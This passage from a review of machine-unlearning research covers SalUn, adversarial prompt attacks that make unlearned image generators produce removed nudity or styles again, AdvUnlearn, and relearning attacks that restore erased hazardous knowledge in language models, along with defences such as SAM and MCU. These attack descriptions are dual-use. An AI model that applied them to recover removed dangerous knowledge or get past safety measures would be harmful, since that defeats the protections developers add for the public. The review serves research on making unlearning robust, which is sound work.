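| Fine-tuning on retain set | 0.63% | 99.88% | 94.06% | 2.70% | 3.78 | 2.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.69% | 99.50% | 94.01% | 1.70% | 4.12 | 0.1 |
| Random labels | 7.61% | 99.67% | 92.83% | 37.36% | 7.15 | 2.6 |
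| SalUn | 2.85% | 99.62% | 93.93% | 14.39% | 1.15 | 2.7 |

The membership score comes from an attack designed to detect whether an image was in the training data. The average gap is the mean distance from retraining, in percentage points, over the first four columns. A higher error on the forget set isn't necessarily better, because the retrained network had never seen those images and still got about 95% of them right by learning from similar ones. Random labelling overshoots the retrained network's error, and its extreme membership score could let an attacker identify which images someone had tried to remove.

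SalUn came closest to retraining overall and took about a sixteenth of the time. The 0.2% gap highlighted in the paper's abstract is less representative, because it seems to be the difference in forget-set error when half of the training images had to be forgotten. In that test the average gap was 2.65 points, and accuracy on the retain set fell to 94.3%, compared with 100% for retraining. Fan and colleagues warn against judging a method by a single measure.

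They also tried to stop the image generator Stable Diffusion from drawing ten kinds of object, one at a time. After SalUn, a separate classifier judged that an average of 99.82% of the pictures did not contain the unwanted object. The figure was 99.40% for an earlier method, ESD, and only 42.54% for another, Forget-Me-Not. Retraining Stable Diffusion was too expensive, so they could not make the comparison with a retrained model that defines unlearning. They tested only whether the object appears in response to an ordinary prompt.

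In the September 2024 talk *Empowering Machine Unlearning through Model Sparsity and Beyond* at Michigan State, Liu presented weight saliency, together with networks with few non-zero weights, as a way to bring approximate unlearning closer to exact unlearning. Only the CIFAR-10 results are relevant to this claim, and they support it.

### Unlearned image generators under attack

The same month that SalUn appeared, others in Liu's group showed that ordinary tests can miss failures of unlearning. *To Generate or Not* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested image generators whose developers had used unlearning to remove nudity, painting styles or objects. Small, deliberate changes to the prompt could make these generators produce the removed content again. The attacker in these tests could see the model's parameters, which would be a strong assumption for a commercial service but is realistic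 for Stable Diffusion, since anyone can download it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the same attack on more methods in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. When the unwanted object was a church, the attack succeeded against SalUn 62% of the time. In SalUn's own test, 99.6% of the pictures had contained no church. The two papers used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large for the prompts to explain much of it.

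Their remedy, AdvUnlearn, applies adversarial training to unlearning. In each round, a simulated attacker looks for a prompt that brings the unwanted content back, and the trainer then adjusts the model to resist that prompt. Attacker and trainer have separate objectives, as in the bi-level methods that Liu had been teaching. The results for nudity show why the simplest version wasn't good enough:

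| Version | Part of the model changed | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | image network | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | image network | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | image network | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

FID measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Adversarial training alone made the attack succeed less often but made ordinary pictures much worse. Zhang and colleagues then added a retain set of 243 harmless prompts, which restored most of the quality but removed most of the robustness. Combining adversarial training with the retain set worked only when they trained the text encoder instead, the part that turns the prompt into numbers. Even then, FID rose from 16.70 to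 19.34, and the pictures matched their prompts slightly less well. SalUn resisted the attack better than AdvUnlearn in this test, but its FID was 33.62.

AdvUnlearn did better with narrower targets. After it removed Van Gogh's style, the attack succeeded 2% of the time, against 36% for ESD, and image quality hardly changed. But a different attack, which works on the model's internal representation of words rather than on text, succeeded 28% of the time against the Van Gogh model and 39% against the nudity model. Training is also slow, taking about 22 hours on one graphics processor for the full 1,000 rounds at 79 seconds each. A quicker version takes under three and a half hours, but the first attack succeeds against it 29% of the time.

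Zhang and colleagues present the text encoder as a part that plugs into related image generators. It worked well in the next version of Stable Diffusion but less well in DreamShaper, a more distant relative, where the attack still succeeded 61% of the time. Because the encoder is easy to swap, anyone who downloads a public model can also put the original encoder back instead of attacking the prompt.

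### Whether the new problems are too hard

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025, published at ICML in 2026), Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out that the field spent a decade on small changes to images, a well-defined problem, and still hasn't solved it. They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models.

Unlearning is one of the six case studies. The original task was to remove a known data point, and exact solutions to it exist. The new task may be to remove everything a model knows about bioweapons while keeping its knowledge of virology, and no formal definition separates the two. The attacker has also become stronger. Someone who wants a classifier to fail gains nothing by retraining it, since anyone can ruin a model that way. Someone who wants dangerous knowledge from a language model may fine-tune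 it or remove parts of it, and doesn't care if it gets worse at everything else. A model that fails to state a fact may also still contain it, so a good test result could just mean that the tester didn't try hard enough.

Rando and colleagues also consider replies to their argument. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true on average but see little improvement in the worst case, and a single successful attack on a capable enough model could be serious. Like Carlini and colleagues in 2019, they want others to judge a study according to its purpose, and for scientific work they recommend small, formally defined problems.

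By that standard, SalUn's CIFAR-10 test is the soundest experiment here, because it has a known forget set and a retrained model to compare with. It is also the furthest from what people now want unlearning to do. AdvUnlearn falls somewhere in between. It limits how the attacker may change the prompt, which makes methods comparable, but it relies on a detector to identify nudity. The jump from 2% to 28% under another attack is the kind of result Rando and colleagues have in mind.

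Later reviews suggest that their doubts about definition and evaluation were justified. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists both among the field's fundamental challenges. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) adds two open problems, formal guarantees and robustness against relearning, in which a little further training restores the removed knowledge.

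## Making unlearning last, 2025 and 2026

In September 2024, Liu presented unlearning as a technique that a better choice of weights could bring close to full retraining. By 2025, many of his talks were about how it fails. His own list, *Talks & Workshops*, includes "Robust Unlearning: A Hard but Necessary Goal" for the ContinualAI seminar series, "When Unlearning Fails" for a workshop at the computer vision conference ICCV, and a tutorial on "Securing Foundation Models Against Forgetting Failures" at the IEEE Military Communications Conference.

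Liu still saw benefits in unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning for Generative AI*, the abstract of a June seminar at the University of Florida, Liu (2025) described how it could improve safety training for models that handle both images and text. The rest of the seminar was about relearning attacks that use only a small part of the forgotten data. In a seminar with the same title at the University of Michigan, Liu discussed both relearning and methods for finding the most influential weights.

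### How removed knowledge comes back

The fullest record of this teaching is the slides for a December 2025 webinar of the International Neural Network Society. In *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Liu gives the example of a model that has unlearned four people's ID numbers and answers "I don't know" when asked for one. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on the names and ID numbers of two other people. After that, the model gives the first person's number again, although the attacker never supplied it.

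Liu explains this with a story about a boy whose mother asks him to take out the rubbish. He hides it in his room, and the house looks clean. The mother then lets the dog sniff a small sample of rubbish, and the dog finds the rest.

This explanation depends on the knowledge still being in the model. Relearning alone doesn't prove that it is, because fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), which Triantafillou co-wrote, tests the two possibilities using image classifiers. After unlearning, the classifiers got about 50% of the forget set right. Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images, raised this to nearly 100%. A network retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50%, so the unlearned networks must have kept something that the retrained one never had. The same effect appeared across many unlearning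 methods.

### Min-max training on the weights

Liu's group answered with the method it knew best. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, wrote unlearning as a contest between a trainer and a relearning attacker:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of forget loss(θ + δ) + λ × retain loss(θ) ]

Here δ is a change to the model's weights θ, not to the input as in adversarial training, and ρ is the largest change allowed. The forget loss is low when the model has forgotten, so the attacker tries to raise it. The retain term is the same as in the usual unlearning objective.

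Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its forget loss is aθ²/2. At θ = 0 the loss is zero whatever a is, so a test without an attack gives the same result for a steep solution as for a flat one. If an attacker shifts the weight by 0.1, the loss rises to 0.5 when a = 100, but only to 0.005 when a = 1. To do the same damage to the flat solution, the attacker has to shift the weight by 1, ten times as far. Flatness therefore makes relearning harder but not impossible.

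Searching for the worst weight change at every step would be slow, so Fan and colleagues approximate the loss near the current weights by a straight slope. The worst change then has a simple formula:

δ = ρ × gradient / length of the gradient

In each round, the trainer computes the gradient of the forget loss and moves the weights a distance ρ up it. The trainer then recomputes the forget gradient there, adds the retain gradient from the original weights, and uses the sum to take an ordinary step down from those weights. This requires one extra gradient computation per round. Other researchers had designed the procedure, called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), to help networks perform better on new data. To a first approximation, it adds ρ times the length of the forget gradient to the forget loss, which penalises steep solutions.

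The formula differs from a real attack in two ways. First, it gives the attacker and trainer a single shared objective, the simplification Liu had criticised in 2021, whereas a real attacker may use an ordinary training loss. Second, it allows only a very small change to the model's weights. Fan and colleagues set ρ, which limits the length of the whole change, to 0.01, so in a model with seven billion weights a typical weight moves by about one ten-millionth. The attackers in their tests had no such limit.

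### What sharpness-aware unlearning achieved

The main test used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open language model, and the biosecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The attacker fine-tuned the unlearned model for one pass over 20, 40 or 60 texts from the forget set, or for three passes over 20 texts. Fan and colleagues averaged the results over five random choices of texts.

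They added SAM to three unlearning methods: negative preference optimisation (NPO), gradient difference (GradDiff) and representation misdirection (RMU). GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. RMU pushes the model's internal representation of forgotten text towards a random target. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. On the dangerous questions, a lower percentage is better, and guessing would score 25%.

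| Method | General knowledge | Dangerous questions, no attack | 20 texts | 40 texts | 60 texts | 20 texts, three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| GradDiff | 43% | 27% | 55% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff + SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU + SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% | 59% |

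SAM helped in every case. For NPO and GradDiff, it helped more when the attacker had 20 texts than 40 or 60. After one pass through 20 texts, the NPO model with SAM still scored close to chance. With 60 texts, which is still very little data, the same model got 55% right, only eight points below the version without SAM.

The gain for RMU was at most five points. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them. They report that adding SAM barely reduces general knowledge, which is true when each method is compared with its own SAM version. But NPO with SAM, the most robust combination, scored 15 points lower on general knowledge than RMU did from the same starting model.

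The results on copyrighted text are weaker. The MUSE benchmark measures how much of a text a model can reproduce word for word, and how much it knows about the content. On the Harry Potter books, the original model scored 99.6 for reproduction. Unlearning with NPO reduced this to zero, but relearning brought it back to 67.5, or to 58.4 with SAM. On BBC news articles, unlearning reduced the score from 58.3 to zero, but relearning restored nearly all of it, to 56.6, or to 51.5 with SAM. A larger ρ of 0.1 lowered the score for the books to 53.0, but the model's score for knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 35.5 to 23.9.

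SAM also protected against an attack that its formula does not directly target, in which adversarial text is put before the question. This attack undid much of NPO's forgetting but none of the SAM version's. Fan and colleagues found that ordinary NPO hardly changed the first few words of the model's answers, while SAM changed those as well. SAM also helped when the attacker fine-tuned on unrelated material such as news, school mathematics and film reviews.

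### Later attempts

Unrelated fine-tuning is a practical problem even without an attacker, because customers often adapt models. According to *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), another paper from Liu's group, earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the removed information. The group looked for weights at which the information stays removed both before and after fine-tuning. Training with one unrelated dataset also improved robustness to unanticipated fine-tuning tasks. Across six tasks on WMDP, the method was on average 23% more robust than RMU.

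In October 2025 the group returned to the zeroth-order methods of Liu's first tutorials. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the unlearning objective and changed only the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. They found that cruder optimisers often made unlearning more lasting. One of them, 1-bit Adam, keeps only the sign of each number in an update, so (0.9, −0.1, 0.4) becomes (1, −1, 1).

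Lang and colleagues compared models unlearned with 1-bit Adam, ordinary Adam and Sophia, an optimiser that uses second derivatives. Before compression, the models had forgotten the text roughly equally well. When they rounded the weights to four bits, more of the removed text came back with Adam than with 1-bit Adam, and the most came back with Sophia.

They argue that an imprecise optimiser can settle only where small errors in the weights do little harm. A zeroth-order estimate also helps because it compares the loss at randomly shifted weights, so on average it follows the slope of a smoothed loss, averaged over a small neighbourhood. Fan and colleagues had tested this kind of smoothing directly, and it gave some protection, though less than SAM. Zeroth-order steps alone make unlearning less precise, so Lang and colleagues combined them with ordinary gradient steps.

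Other groups have also used SAM. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026), for instance, uses it to remove hallucinations from models that handle images and text. But in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues argue that SAM mostly changes the wrong part of a model's representations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Across many texts, these lists vary mostly along a few directions, called the dominant components, and only slightly along the many others, called the minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mainly moves the representations along the dominant components, and that relearning moves them back.

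They measure this with a recovery ratio. If unlearning moves a representation from 10 to 2 along some direction, and relearning moves it back to 9, the attacker has recovered 7/8 of the change. For dominant components the ratio was often above 90%. Their simplified theory gives

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T the number of relearning steps and c a constant. If cσ² is 1 for a dominant direction and 0.01 for a minor one, three steps recover 95% of the change along the first and 3% along the second.

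Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the representations before computing the forget loss. They tested it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 57.6% correctly before unlearning. The attacker fine-tuned the model on 80% of the forget set, and the test used the other 20%, chosen to share as little information as possible with the rest. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned the answers during the attack.

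The existing method MLP Breaking scored 27.3% before the attack and 55.8% after it. Adding MCU lowered the post-attack score only to 52.0%. An earlier technique by other researchers, which removes dominant directions from the gradients, lowered it to 37.2%, and the two together lowered it to 31.6% with almost no loss of general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from the earlier technique. The combined result is still much better against a heavy attack than what SAM achieved with 60 texts, though the models and subjects differed.

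### Whether unlearning promises too much

Even a method that withstood every relearning attack might not make a model safe. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) list three requirements for unlearning, all of which they regard as unsolved: identifying the knowledge to remove, removing it beyond recovery, and testing the effect thoroughly. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this paper and Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper on unlearning for language models, so the two sides of this debate overlap.

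Barez and colleagues focus much of their concern on knowledge with both good and bad uses. They point out that if a developer removes one recipe for a dangerous chemical, the model may still work out another route from different starting materials. SAM can't prevent this, because the second route was never in the forget set. Removing all the chemistry that such a route might use would ruin the model for ordinary chemists.

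Liu's December slides come closest to a reply. He accepts that unlearning is fragile, and distinguishes it from alignment training, which shapes a model's responses without removing what it knows. He says unlearning needs "deep" forgetting, so that nobody can easily reconstruct the erased knowledge. That is a workable definition of the goal, but his own group's MUSE results fall well short of it. Unlearning is also harder to separate from alignment in practice than in the slides, since NPO adapts a method that developers use for alignment.

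He also lists problems that robustness to relearning would not solve. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may reveal removed information in its reasoning, even if the final answer looks safe. Outsiders may be able to infer what a developer removed from the way the unlearned model behaves, which could point an attacker to the sensitive subject. He leaves open how to verify that a model has truly forgotten something.

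The main alternative is to filter hazardous material out of the data before training, which Lang and colleagues briefly mention as another way to resist tampering. A model that never saw the material has no hidden knowledge of it to recover, so an attacker has to teach it from scratch. *From Dormant to Deleted* gives a small-scale example, in which fine-tuning restored the unlearned networks but had no effect on the retrained one. This gives a company that is about to release a model's weights a strong reason to filter the data first.

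Filtering also has limits. Someone has to decide which texts are hazardous, and separating virology from bioweapons is no easier in a dataset than in a model. An attacker who has the missing texts can still train the model on them. Filtering also can't handle requests that arrive after training, such as a person asking a company to delete their data. Liu has always argued for unlearning on the grounds that retraining is expensive. That argument still holds for these later requests, but it is weaker for dangerous subjects that a developer could have identified before training.

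### Workshops without AdvML-Frontiers

AdvML-Frontiers does not seem to have been held since 2024. A biography that Liu's publisher used in May 2026 still gives 2024 as the series' last year. Unlearning now has its own workshops, which Liu usually attends as a speaker.

The programme for ICML's Workshop on Machine Unlearning for Generative AI, held in Vancouver on 18 July 2025, lists Liu's "LLM Unlearning: Opportunities and Limitations" as the opening talk (ICML, 2025). His own list calls it "Promises, Pitfalls, and Prospects". Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spoke next, on "Adversarial ML: harder than ever". The organisers included Yang Liu but not Sijia Liu.

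On the afternoon of 19 October, Liu had two talks at ICCV in Hawaii. One was a 50-minute lecture on unlearning for safer image generators, in ICCV's *Tutorial on Responsible Vision-Language Generative Models* (2025). The other was "When Unlearning Fails", an invited talk at ICCV's *The 2nd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing (U&ME)* (2025). The tutorial's website lists him as a presenter, not a host, but the official list from ICCV (2025) names him as one of three people responsible for the tutorial, with Changhoon Kim and Yezhou Yang.

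He was an invited speaker again, with Triantafillou, at CVPR's *Machine Unlearning for Vision (MUV)* (2026) in Denver in June. The organisers came from Sapienza University of Rome, TU Munich and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. One of the five papers in the MUV proceedings proposes a test for knowledge that remains after unlearning. ICML's 2026 tutorial, *Unlearning Data at Scale*, starts with formal definitions and provable methods for simple cases, then moves on to large models. The unlearning and model editing workshop met for a third time on 9 September 2026, at the European computer vision conference ECCV.

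### The 2026 book

Three of the four speakers from the CVPR 2024 tutorial, all but Triantafillou, have written a book on its subject. Springer published the 264-page *Machine Unlearning for Governance of Foundation Models* (Liu, Liu and Baracaldo, 2026) in May.

They organise the book around optimisation, models and data, as Liu had done in his December slides. Under optimisation, they treat unlearning as an often adversarial problem in which the trainer has to remove knowledge, keep the model useful and resist recovery attacks. The part on models covers where in a network the knowledge is, and the part on data covers how to choose a good forget set. They also review the benchmarks and their weaknesses, and explain why companies often prefer changing a trained model to retraining it repeatedly.

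Even with SAM, a short round of fine-tuning restored most of the BBC articles, so a regulator who wanted proof of deletion would have trouble accepting the methods in the group's own papers. The publisher nevertheless promises methods that are "ready for large-scale, regulated deployment".
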